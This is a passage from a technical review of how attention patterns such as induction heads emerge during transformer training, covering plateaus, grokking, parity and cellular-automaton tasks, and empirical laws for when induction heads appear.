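of its former size. Here r is the share of queries with rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and v is the share of the remaining queries where the context contradicts the usual pair, as when a text on number theory mentions Alan Baker. If both are 10%, the gradient falls to 19%. The induction pattern is just as frequent and reliable as before, but the model learns it later because a simpler pattern already accounts for most of what it would predict.

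The same theory supports the effect of repetition within a sequence. If the relevant pair occurs b times in a much longer context, the gradient for the induction head is about b times as large. This is consistent with the dependence on T/B in the simplified model.

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies several attention patterns that compete for the same heads. In its artificial sequences, each token depends on three groups of earlier positions, which influence it to different degrees. All heads first attended to the most influential group. One head then moved to the next group, and eventually each head specialised in its own group. If the heads' attention started out identical, they never separated, and the model learned only one of the three patterns.

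Yüksel and colleagues saw the same kind of staged learning when they reversed the order of importance, so distance alone can't explain it. When all groups had equal influence, the model learned one of them first by chance and then the other two together. Models trained on less data completed fewer stages. One trained on 600 samples put almost no weight on the least influential group, even after it had begun to overfit. This is good evidence for one specific form of the common idea, that with too few examples, attention can miss the patterns that affect the next token least.

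### Too few steps or too few examples

Zucchet and Muşat's calculations concern training time with unlimited data. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) instead calculated how much data a head needs before copying from the previous token becomes the best solution. Their Bayesian method weighs how well each attention pattern fits the training examples against how large the weights would have to be. It does not consider whether training would reach that pattern.

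For softmax attention, the best solution switches abruptly from uniform attention to copying at a number of training sequences that grows roughly as

L · ln²(L)

where L is the sequence length. Going from 512 to 1,024 tokens therefore takes about 2.5 times as many sequences. Networks trained with Adam switched at close to the predicted amount of data, near 300 sequences in one setting. In linear attention, which has no softmax, the copying pattern emerged gradually and the data requirement grew faster with length.

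A head thus needs both more training steps and more examples when sequences are longer. Lavie and colleagues studied only a single head in a single layer, trained directly to copy the previous token.

### From small models to language models

Some evidence from language models is consistent with slow progress before a sudden change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contribute most to induction heads and found that these examples were spread evenly over training, although the heads appeared within a short period. Influential examples from early, middle and late training all promoted the heads more than random examples did. The heads kept developing even when 95% of the samples from the period in which they appeared were masked. Their sudden appearance therefore doesn't require a sudden change in the training text.

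The theory is much less useful for predicting when a large model will learn a given pattern. Increasing the length from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens would make the plateau about 4 times as long with the smallest exponent in the table above and about 140 times as long with the largest. Nobody has shown that any of these exponents holds at such lengths or in large models, and experiments on controlled text have given conflicting results about how context length affects induction heads.

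Zucchet and colleagues also decided in advance which token was relevant, and in the simplified model it was always the last one. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, had introduced a related task in which the relevant position changes between examples and the model has to recognise the token by its content. They proved that a simplified attention layer can learn this task. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) uses a similar design. In these tasks, exactly one token still matters in each example, while a word in ordinary text may depend a little on many earlier words.

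A long plateau isn't inevitable, either. In another simplified task, where a weak signal occurs in only a few tokens, *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) shows that two gradient steps can be enough for attention to start focusing on those tokens. A sudden drop in loss doesn't prove that a head has found a sparse pattern, because simple networks without attention can also learn abruptly, as Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge.

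## Small models trained on tasks with a known answer

To check whether a sudden drop in loss comes from attention, researchers need to know which tokens the model should attend to. Because nobody can specify this for every word of ordinary text, they train small transformers on artificial tasks. They choose the rules, so they know which earlier tokens determine each answer and can measure how much attention those tokens receive at every stage of training. They can also change one property of the task, such as input length, while keeping the rule the same.

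Researchers also control the supply of examples. If every training step uses new examples, the model can't succeed by memorising them, and a model that fails may have had too few steps. If the model sees the same small set of examples repeatedly, it can memorise them long before it learns the rule behind them.

### Attention improves before the loss does

Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer with a single head to compute moving sums. Each sequence contains 16 random numbers from 1 to 16, a separator, and 16 answers. The first answer repeats the first number. Every later answer is the sum of two neighbouring numbers, minus 17 if the sum is 17 or more. If the numbers begin 5, 9, 14, the answers begin 5, 14, 6. To produce the 6, the head should attend only to the 9 and the 14.

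The share of attention on the right positions rose gradually from nearly 0 to about 0.8 over the whole run. Between steps 50 and 150 it rose noticeably while the loss hardly fell, and only after that did the loss drop suddenly. Partial progress barely affects the loss in this task because a model that used only half of the evidence, such as the 14, could rule out just one of the 17 possible answers.

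Gopalani and Hu tested whether the plateau occurs because the model is slow to learn where to attend by scaling its attention on the right positions during training. The model converged sooner when they multiplied this attention by ten from the first step, and the plateau lasted much longer when they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2.

They also copied weights from a trained model into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining parts from scratch. With copied embeddings, queries and keys, the new model had the correct attention pattern from the start and learned the task without a plateau. The plateau remained when they instead copied the feed-forward block, or the embeddings and output layer. Only copying the weights that set the attention pattern removed the plateau, which suggests that attention is the bottleneck.

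Gopalani and Hu used linear attention because other researchers had blamed the softmax for such plateaus. The plateau was longer with softmax attention, so the softmax may make the problem worse, but it isn't the only cause.

During the plateau, the model got the first answer right, since that only requires copying. At the other positions it mostly repeated itself, and within about 50 steps roughly 80% of its answers matched the next one. Models also learned an easy part first on other tasks. When adding numbers of up to four digits, a model first learned the leading digit of the result, which can only be 0 or 1. When rearranging a list in a specified order, it first produced the right items in the wrong order. If training had stopped on the plateau, these models would have learned the obvious part of the pattern and missed the rest, although every example contained both.

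### Patterns that 10,000 steps did not find

Baherwani and colleagues designed a task in which the main difficulty is finding the right tokens. The model reads a row of random bits and must produce a second row of the same length. Each output bit has its own set of input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The model has to discover these sets, which stay the same throughout training.

A one-layer transformer learned the task in stages when it had 16 input bits, three of them relevant to each output bit. The overall loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model learned another output bit. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads changed together from nearly even attention to the right pattern for that bit. Models with different random starting weights learned the bits in different orders and at different times, although all the bits were equally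 common and had equally complex rules. When training stops, a model can therefore lack some patterns by chance, even if they are no harder than the ones it learned. Chance may matter less in ordinary text, where Wang and colleagues found that the same tokens had similar learning times in different runs.

Baherwani and colleagues then varied the number of input bits and how many of them were relevant, and trained each model for 10,000 steps. The table also lists how many sets of input bits each output bit could depend on.

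| Input bits | Relevant bits | Possible sets | Result within 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 560 | learned |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | almost no progress |
| 32 | 1 | 32 | learned |
| 32 | 3 | 4,960 | no progress |
| 32 | 16 | 601,080,390 | no progress |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | learned |

With 32 bits, the models almost never learned any patterns except the sparsest and densest. The densest is probably easy because attention starts out spread almost evenly over all tokens, which is already right if every bit matters. The hardest patterns were those in which about half of the bits mattered, which is also where there are the most possible sets of bits.

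In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, extra copies of the relevant token shortened the plateau because attending to any copy helped. In the parity task, a model that misses even one relevant bit can do no better than guess at random, so extra relevant bits make the search harder until they include most of the row.

Baherwani and colleagues call some of these tasks "unlearnable", but they mean only that the models didn't learn them within 10,000 steps. The runs don't show whether 100,000 steps would have been enough. The models struggled to learn which positions to attend to. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the right positions, the models learned almost immediately. With 8 relevant bits out of 16, the assisted model converged in fewer than 1,000 steps.

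Their other task has a simple attention pattern but a longer input. A cellular automaton is a row of coloured cells that changes step by step. A lookup table determines each cell's new colour from the old colours of that cell and its two neighbours. The main experiment used four colours, and each sequence listed 16 successive rows generated with one of 256 tables. To predict a cell, the model needs the three nearest cells in the previous row and enough evidence from earlier rows to work out which table applies.

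Those three cells are 7 to 9 tokens back in a row of 8 cells, and 511 to 513 tokens back in a row of 512, where the full sequence has 8,192 tokens. A four-layer transformer learned the short rows easily, but the plateau in its loss lasted longer as the rows grew. With 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. Adding a bonus for attention to the right cells shortened the plateau to about 100 steps, whatever the row length. Baherwani and colleagues counted the plateau as over when the loss fell below 1.3, just under the 1.39 that random guessing among four colours gives. The models had therefore started to learn by then, but took longer to master the task.

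Changing the number of tables or colours usually didn't change the length of the plateau. Adding rows shortened it at first, because the extra rows helped to identify the table, and then lengthened it. Longer rows put the relevant cells further back and also add irrelevant cells, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. The comparison is further complicated because Baherwani and colleagues kept the number of tokens per training step constant, so the model saw fewer separate sequences per step when the rows were longer.

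### How architecture changes the number of steps needed

An amount of training that is too small for one architecture can be plenty for another. MLP-Mixer, which combines positions using fixed learned weights and doesn't compare the content of tokens, learned the parity task about ten times faster than the transformer. It also made progress with 32 bits, three of them relevant, when the transformer and five other architectures made none. The parity task suits it because the relevant positions never change. On cellular automata it did worse than the transformer, probably because it must learn the three-cell window separately at every position, whereas an attention head can learn it once.

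More attention heads also helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches independently for the right pattern, so extra heads raise the chance that one finds it. They also fixed the model's total width at 128 entries and divided it among different numbers of heads. Even a model with 128 single-entry heads learned the parity task quickly. On cellular automata, models with such narrow heads learned more slowly and ended with a slightly higher loss, perhaps because the heads had too little room for information about the table.

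Tokui and colleagues found that language models with fewer, wider heads were better at retrieval. The two results are compatible if narrow heads can find fixed positions but are too small to match detailed content, although neither experiment tested this directly.

Extra layers improved results on cellular automata with many tables but worsened them on the parity task. A one-layer model learned parity, but models with 8 or 12 layers did not learn it within 10,000 steps. A larger model can therefore miss a pattern that a smaller one finds with the same amount of training.

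### Simple solutions that delay better ones

The easy and hard parts of the moving-sum task concern different answers, but in other tasks a model can predict the same answer using either a simple pattern or a better one. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, using sequences made from two or three distinct symbols. For each sequence, they drew a new random table of the probability of each symbol given the previous one, so the model had to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself.

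A model can predict the next symbol from how often each symbol has occurred so far, which is the unigram strategy. The bigram strategy is better, because it counts only the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Suppose A and B have been equally common, and B followed seven of the eight earlier As. When another A appears, the unigram estimate for B is about 0.5, while the best bigram estimate is

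(7 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.8

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate from being extreme when there are few observations. To apply this strategy, a model needs an induction head that attends to all the tokens that followed earlier As, so it can count them.

Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks. It first gave every symbol the same probability, and soon came close to the unigram strategy. After a long period of slight improvement, it switched abruptly to the bigram strategy. A one-layer transformer never made this switch.

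Edelman and colleagues also tested whether the unigram strategy helped or hindered learning of the bigram strategy. They trained other models on tables that make all symbols equally common in the long run, so counting symbols is useless. These models learned the bigram strategy much faster and without a long plateau, and they kept their advantage when tested on the original kind of sequence.

This is good evidence that the simple solution delayed the better one, but Edelman and colleagues say only that it "may delay" it. Caution is reasonable because the new tables are also simpler. With two equally frequent symbols, changes from A to B and from B to A must be equally likely, so one number describes the whole table, while the original tables need two.

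Their analysis of a simplified model suggests how the delay arises. The first gradient step moves the second layer towards matching the current symbol, but it mostly pushes the first layer to attend to the current token instead of the previous one. Together, this first layer and the barely changed second layer carry out the unigram strategy. The gradient favours the previous token only once the second layer has begun to match symbols. Muşat and colleagues derived the same order, but it was harder to see in the full transformer.

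The analysis also predicted that the first layer would temporarily attend to tokens one, three and five places back, although only the first is useful. Edelman and colleagues then found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the loss dropped, which makes the proposed mechanism more credible.

Simple solutions can also help, as the recurring vector did in the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues. Learning that vector drew attention to the right position, while the unigram strategy reinforces attention to tokens that the bigram strategy should ignore, which may explain the difference.

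When each symbol depended on the previous two, transformers with three heads per layer went through unigram, bigram and trigram stages in turn. Models with a single head never did better than the bigram strategy. Such a model may have too few heads, even though its loss curve looks like that of a model on a plateau that needs more training.

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assume unlimited training data. With a limited set of examples, a model can also easily lower its loss by memorising them.

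### Grokking

Sometimes a model fits its training examples almost perfectly and only much later begins to get new examples right. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named this effect in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on half of the division table modulo 97, where numbers start again from 0 after 96. They gave the model each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to infer everything about the numbers from the table. Its accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and approached perfection only after nearly a million.

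On the plateaus described so far, the training loss stays high until the model finds the pattern. In grokking, the training loss is already low before then, so you can't tell from it that the model has missed anything.

The delay was longer with fewer examples. Power and colleagues trained models on about 25% to 30% of the table for a task about rearranging five objects. In this range, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the number of steps by five to eight. The time needed to fit the training examples hardly changed.

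More training steps can therefore partly make up for missing examples. But for the formula x³ + xy² + y, the models never generalised within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. As with the parity task, we can't tell whether a longer run would have succeeded.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what changes inside a model when it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The finished model treats numbers as angles. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a full turn brings the result back to the start, just as 113 counts as 0. For inputs a and b, the model scores each possible answer c by

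cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

which is largest when c is correct. It adds up these scores for five values of k, because one value isn't enough to separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99.

Nanda and colleagues found that removing these five frequencies from the model's output reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything else lowered its loss by 70%. Once they knew the mechanism, they could look for it earlier in training by measuring how well the model did with only these frequencies and how well it did without them.

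| Phase | Epochs | What happens inside the model | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | it fits the training sums without the five frequencies | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | the five frequencies gradually take over | still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | the memorised answers disappear | drops suddenly |

The model had therefore largely learned the rule before its answers to new sums improved. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The angle method gives the right answers with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. With less weight decay the delay was longer, and without weight decay or any similar limit on the weights, their models didn't grok at all. Weight decay isn't always essential, though, because Power and colleagues didn't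 use it in their million-step run.

With enough training data, the delay disappeared, and the losses on training sums and new sums fell together. Training can also produce solutions other than this form of the angle method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which different training settings produced different circuits for the same task.

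### Why the general rule comes late

In *Grokking as Structural Inference*, Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) argue that attention causes much of the wait before the model generalises, even though the input in these sums is only a few tokens long and a head seems unlikely to struggle to find the two numbers. In their account, the feed-forward block memorises the training sums while attention is still poorly placed, which brings the training loss close to zero and leaves almost no gradient to improve attention. They prove that, for weights of a given size, the gradient can't exceed a limit proportional to the square root of the loss. If the loss falls by a factor of 10,000, the limit falls by a factor of 100. Weight decay must then weaken the memorised solution until the loss rises slightly and attention can start to improve again. Musat and colleagues derived a similar shrinking of the gradient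 for induction heads when a model has memorised common word pairs.

In experiments by Hidajat and colleagues on addition modulo 113, the gradient for attention collapsed after memorisation, as predicted. Attention concentrated on the two numbers before accuracy on new sums rose. The researchers also added a penalty for attention in the wrong places. Doubling the penalty roughly halved the delay between memorisation and the rise in accuracy, until the delay reached a minimum.

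Forcing attention onto the irrelevant tokens kept accuracy on new sums at chance, as expected, since a model can't add numbers it can't read. Perfect attention led to only partial generalisation when the size of the feed-forward weights wasn't also controlled, so attention was not the only bottleneck.

The theory covers a single head that always answers from the same position, and it assumes that the feed-forward block will find a good solution once attention is right. It is also unclear how well the theory fits the results of Nanda and colleagues, in which the circuit began to form straight after memorisation, when the training loss was already tiny. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives attention no special role and explains the length of the delay as the time training takes to shrink the weights to a solution with a small overall size.

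The size of the model can also decide whether there is a delay at all. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how long small transformers took to learn division modulo various primes, and how long the same models took to memorise an equal amount of random data. If f is the fraction of a model's estimated storage capacity that the data would fill, then

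epochs to memorise ≈ 12.07 · e^(11.1 f)

Data that would fill half of a model's capacity take about 3,100 epochs to memorise, while data that would fill a tenth take about 37. Smaller models therefore memorise the same table more slowly. In the experiments, they often learned the general rule first, without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the table. Larger models memorised the table first and learned the rule later.

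Song and Ye found that the model size at which memorising becomes faster than generalising was correlated with the size at which all ten of their runs showed a delay, though the two were consistently offset. Their formulas predicted that for large enough primes, no model size would grok reliably. For the primes 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in every run. A model can thus fit its training data without learning the general rule because it is large enough to memorise quickly. A smaller model trained on the same data might not have this problem.

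Grokking can also extend a rule that the model already has. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied questions that require a model to combine two facts that share an entity. Models followed the same path whether or not they had grokked, with the middle layers identifying the shared entity. During grokking, the model gradually connected this existing circuit to facts that had little support in training. A model whose training stops too early may therefore have the right mechanism and still fail on the rarer facts.

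### How far these tasks resemble language

The parity and cellular-automata tasks are strict tests of attention. In the parity task, attending to most but not all of the relevant tokens does not improve the prediction, whereas in ordinary text a few useful words usually help at least slightly. The relevant positions are also fixed, either absolutely or relative to the current cell, but a language model must often find a token by its content. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that content-based patterns, such as induction heads, may behave differently. Their small models trained for fewer steps than the Pythia language models, which trained for 143,000. Their experiments on Pythia also link new abilities to new attention patterns, but only for simple skills in models with fewer than one billion parameters.

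Some of the same symptoms appear in language models. On the moving-sum plateau, the model's internal vectors at different positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Gopalani and Hu found that the similarity in Pythia models started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it was 0.93 at step 150 and fell to 0.43 by step 600. Many of the early Pythia outputs repeated one token. These symptoms were brief and came very early in training, so they don't show that slow attention also causes language models to miss subtle patterns later.

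Training on artificial data can carry over to text, which is another sign of resemblance. Baherwani and colleagues trained language models with 160 million parameters on sequences from a type of cellular automaton before training them on text. These models learned to repeat earlier phrases sooner than models trained only on text, even counting the extra training. They did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists sooner. The comparison is tentative because it used only four random starting points per method.

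Findings about grokking are harder to apply to language models, which usually see most of their training text only about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters that uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token. The loss on different groups of training text levelled off at different times. Accuracy on related test questions improved later, with longer delays for the groups that took longer to learn. The model as a whole therefore had no single point at which it began to generalise.

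However, a model can reach a low loss on a text without memorising it, by learning from similar texts, which is already a form of generalisation. The test scores also came from copies of the model that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the delay may not reflect the original training alone.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, avoided the fine-tuning by testing grammar directly. They trained small language models and checked whether the models gave a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch", than to the same sentence with "sketches". They divided the test sentences by whether the key phrase, in either version, had appeared word for word in the training text. Models with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy first on the sentences whose phrase had appeared,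 and took another 100 to 900 training steps to reach it on the others. Attention from the word being tested to the word it depends on increased mainly in a few heads, which differed between grammatical rules.

Random divisions of the test sentences did not reproduce this lag. But phrases that occur word for word probably also contain more common words, and the random divisions don't control for that. Only six of the 67 grammar tests met the requirements for the analysis, and one of those six showed no lag. The longest lag was under 1,000 steps, whereas the transformer that learned division modulo 97 needed about a thousand times as many steps to generalise as it had needed to fit its training examples.

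## Controlled text: which regularities produce induction heads

Researchers can also train language models on text and vary only a few of its properties. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) did this in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* to study induction heads, which continue repeated text by attending to whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. They measured how much text a model needs before an induction head appears, and how often and how reliably pairs of tokens have to repeat. Controlling these properties separates rare patterns from unreliable ones, which ordinary text tends to mix.

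### Deciding when a head has appeared

A head's prefix-matching score is the average weight it puts on the token that an induction head should attend to, so a perfect induction head scores 1. A head can score well by luck in very short texts. Aoyama and colleagues calculated that, with windows of four tokens, a score must reach 0.72 to rule out chance at the 1% level. Models trained on windows of 4, 8 or 16 tokens showed no real improvement, so the team left them out of the analysis of timing.

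In the other models, the score stayed near zero, climbed steeply and then levelled off. The team fitted three connected straight lines to this curve and took the first bend as the point of emergence, when a head begins to form but may still be weak.

### A law for the amount of text

The analysis covered 29 models with 50 to 350 million parameters, which the team trained on a billion tokens of web text, and six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. If each update of the parameters uses B sequences of C tokens, induction heads emerge after about

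tokens = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the other two factors are 5.7 and 13.9, which gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. For the Pythia models' settings, B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the factors are 79 and 18, which gives about 820 million tokens, or 390 updates. The Pythia settings therefore take 18 times as much text but a seventh as many updates. Even 820 million tokens is less than 0.3% of what the Pythia models trained on, so too little training is unlikely to explain a missing induction head in a finished model of this kind.

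The correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens (r = 0.986) overstates the law's precision. The number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by B and C, so B and C appear on both sides of the comparison. In a stricter test, which predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

The team also trained some models from three random starting points. These are the averages for batches of 16 sequences:

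| Window length (tokens) | Updates, measured | Tokens, measured | Tokens, from the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 16 million |
| 256 | 6,700 | 28 million | 27 million |
| 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million | 46 million |
| 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million | 60 million |

The law is least accurate for the longest windows. It also overstates the benefit of very large batches. Going from 128 to 512 sequences per batch should cut the number of updates needed for the head to form by 40%, but the measured cut was 16%. Once batches are large, adding more text to each update hardly makes the head form earlier, so a model trained for few updates could lack it despite training on a lot of text.

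Model size had no detectable effect on how much text a model needed, but given the margin of error, a model a hundred times larger might need anywhere from just over half as much to nearly twice as much. All the models above 350 million parameters were Pythia models with the same batch size and window length, so nobody has checked the law's two exponents above that size.

### Frequency and reliability

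For the next experiment, the team generated artificial text by counting which tokens follow which in real web text and sampling sequences of 64 tokens from these counts. They controlled two kinds of repetition in the second half of each sequence.

Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as last time. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is followed by B again and the second E by F again, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and the second F ends the sequence, so the reliability is 0.5.

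The team trained 60 models, one for every combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. The plot of final prefix-matching scores shows a fairly sharp boundary between models with and without induction heads. They fitted it as

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, reliability has to be about 0.89 if only 1% of tokens are repeats, but about 0.37 is enough if 10% are. Models well below this threshold formed no induction heads. The formula is only approximate near the threshold, since a reliability of 0.3 was already enough when 10% of tokens were repeats.

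Reliability mattered more than frequency. An induction head formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, where 3% of the controlled tokens start a repeated pair. None formed at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, where 9% do, because the pattern was wrong nine times out of ten. According to the fitted boundary, a cue that is half as reliable has to occur about six times as often. The simple calculation from sampling error also requires a weaker cue to occur more often, by a factor of four if it shifts the odds half as far.

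Other properties of the text mattered mainly near the boundary. The team built artificial languages with token frequencies that were equal, bell-shaped or as skewed as in real language. In some of these languages, tokens also fell into categories whose members behave alike, roughly as nouns and verbs do. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only the language with both skewed frequencies and categories produced induction heads. With both values at 0.9, neither property was necessary.

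Languages in which the current token had no influence on the next produced no induction heads by the prefix-matching score, even at 0.9 and 0.9. Other measures did find similar behaviour in these models, and the team can't yet explain the disagreement. A high prefix-matching score doesn't guarantee correct answers. Some models near the boundary had strong induction heads but were poor at naming the repeated token. One would expect this if a head learns where to attend before the model makes full use of what the head copies.

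### Would longer training move the boundary?

In the paper, the team trained each of its own models on one billion tokens, seen once. On natural text with windows of 64 tokens, the law predicts that induction heads emerge in less than 150 million tokens for batches of up to 512 sequences. The models in the grid therefore trained on at least seven times as many tokens as the law suggests is normal. Even at a frequency of 0.01, they saw about five million controlled repeats.

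However, a billion tokens is very little by current standards, and the team didn't repeat the failed runs with more. In the mathematical theories of sparse attention, a weaker signal lengthens the plateau but doesn't make it permanent, so some models just below the boundary may still have been on a plateau when training stopped. The step size also shrank during each run, which would have slowed late progress. A fair test would need new runs with a longer schedule, since continuing the old ones at their final step size might achieve little.

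At the lowest reliabilities, more training might not help. Two samples from the same table of likely next tokens will sometimes match by chance. If pairs repeat no more often than this, an induction head can't improve on predictions made from the table alone.

The boundary also doesn't carry over directly to natural text. In 64-token windows of the team's web text, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of 0.30, yet models trained on this text formed induction heads after about 21 million tokens. This is probably because repetition in natural text is uneven. When the first syllable of a surname recurs, the rest of the name nearly always follows, while almost anything can follow "the". The artificial text applied the same repetition rates to every token, so it had no small group of highly reliable tokens for a head to learn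 from.

### Does a longer context help or hinder?

According to the law, induction heads appear after 35% fewer updates when the window length doubles. Zucchet and colleagues found the opposite on their task of recalling one pair from a list, where doubling the number of pairs meant that learning took almost five times as many updates. The proof by Muşat and colleagues for a similar task gives a factor of four.

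Part of the disagreement comes from the unit of measurement. Longer windows contain more tokens, so the language models still needed 1.3 times as much text. The recall task would need about 9.5 times as much if the batch size stayed the same. Longer contexts therefore require more text in both cases.

The rest comes from what a longer context contains. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that it has three effects on a language model:

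- Each update draws on more tokens, which gives a better estimate of how to change the parameters.
- Natural text contains more repetition in longer windows. From 64 to 1,024 tokens, frequency rises from 0.17 to 0.46 and reliability from 0.07 to 0.14.
- The head has to find its match among more tokens, and often further back.

The recall task mostly isolates the difficulty of finding the match, because the model answers one question per list regardless of the list's length. Additional pairs make the match harder to find without giving the model more to learn from. A language model, by contrast, learns from its prediction at every position, so doubling the window also doubles the number of predictions it learns from.

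The law can help separate the effect of more tokens from that of more repetition. If the window length doubles while the number of sequences halves, the number of tokens per update stays the same, but the law still predicts 16% fewer updates. This fits the idea that more repetition helps even without more tokens per update.

These benefits appear to run out as windows get longer. In the table above, going from 64 to 256 tokens cut the number of updates by two thirds, but going from 1,024 to 2,048 cut it by only 11%. The team saw hints that induction heads emerge later again at still longer windows. They consider it plausible but unproven that this happens because the difficulty of finding the match becomes the main factor. Extrapolating the law to windows of 100,000 tokens would be unwise, because the two kinds of experiment disagree most there.

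### Which part has to form first

An induction circuit has several parts, none of which is much use alone. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how the parts depend on one another. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two labelled handwritten characters followed by one of the two again, whose label it had to predict. The labels changed at random between sequences. The model soon learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave an accuracy of 50%. Its accuracy stayed there for a long time and then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

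Singh and colleagues then used a method they call clamping, in which they supplied some working parts of the circuit from the first training step and let the model learn the rest. They did this in a version of the model with a single head in the second layer.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
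| attention to the previous token | everything else | much the same |
| the whole first layer | matching and copying | plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| copying the label to the output | first layer and matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| first layer and copying | matching | almost smoothly |
| first layer and matching | copying | smoothly |

When only one part was missing, the model learned it without much of a plateau. The delay arises when several parts have to develop together. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is the product of three learned quantities. If each is at a tenth of its final strength, the output is at a thousandth of its final strength, so early progress barely affects the loss.

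These experiments don't show that any one part must form first. Muşat and colleagues proved that the parts of their simplified model form in a fixed order, with attention to the previous token last. The two results are compatible, because if attention to the previous token forms quickly once the other parts are ready, supplying it early should save little time, and it saved little. But the character task has only two pairs per sequence, so even an untrained first layer gives the second a usable signal. Supplying attention to the previous token might save much more time in a longer context. A real transformer also has to learn to keep each layer's output separate, which Muşat's model does by design. This difference may be why supplying the whole first layer helped so much more.

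Adding more kinds of characters delayed only the learning of matching, and adding more labels delayed only the learning of copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they didn't test this.

The model also learned sooner with all eight second-layer heads than with any one of them alone, although each could eventually learn the task by itself. But on the simpler task in which Zucchet and colleagues marked a single relevant token, doubling the number of heads lengthened the plateau by about 12%, though they didn't adjust the learning rate for each size.

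### Tasks that need several circuits in turn

An induction head can only repeat an answer that is already in the text. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a model has to work out that the task is to name capitals. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built an artificial version of this problem in *Beyond Induction Heads*. It has three tasks, each of which labels the same items differently. The model sees four items with their labels under one task and must then label an item that isn't among them.

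A two-layer transformer with one head per layer went through three stages:

| Accuracy | First layer attends to | Second layer attends to |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | the new item only | the new item only |
| about 75% | the labels in the examples | the new item only |
| 100% | each label's own item | the labels, now combined with their items |

At first the model used what it had memorised and not the examples, so it could do little better than pick one of the three tasks at random. In the middle stage it used the labels, but not the information about which item each label belonged to. In the last stage its first layer began to pair each label with its item, much as a previous-token head pairs adjacent tokens in an induction circuit.

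Minegishi and colleagues worked out why unpaired labels help, using a simpler case with two tasks in which every item has its own label. Suppose the new item's label is P under one task and Q under the other. If Q appears among the examples, it belongs to a different item, so the answer must be P. With K items and four examples, the wrong label appears among the examples with probability 4/(K − 1). For eight items that is 4/7, so a model that guesses in the remaining cases has an expected accuracy of 79%, compared with 50% for a model that ignores the examples. The measured accuracies closely matched the theory.

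A model that stopped training in the middle stage would miss the pairing between items and labels, and its good accuracy could hide this. Minegishi and colleagues relate this stage to an earlier finding that large language models often do well even when the labels in their examples are random. The resemblance suggests, but doesn't show, that those models stopped at the same stage, because a fully trained model might also benefit from the labels alone.

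The stages were much harder to see in models with several heads per layer. Different heads could learn different circuits at the same time, and accuracy rose smoothly, although the attention patterns of individual heads still changed abruptly.

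## Checkpoints: when attention patterns appear in language models

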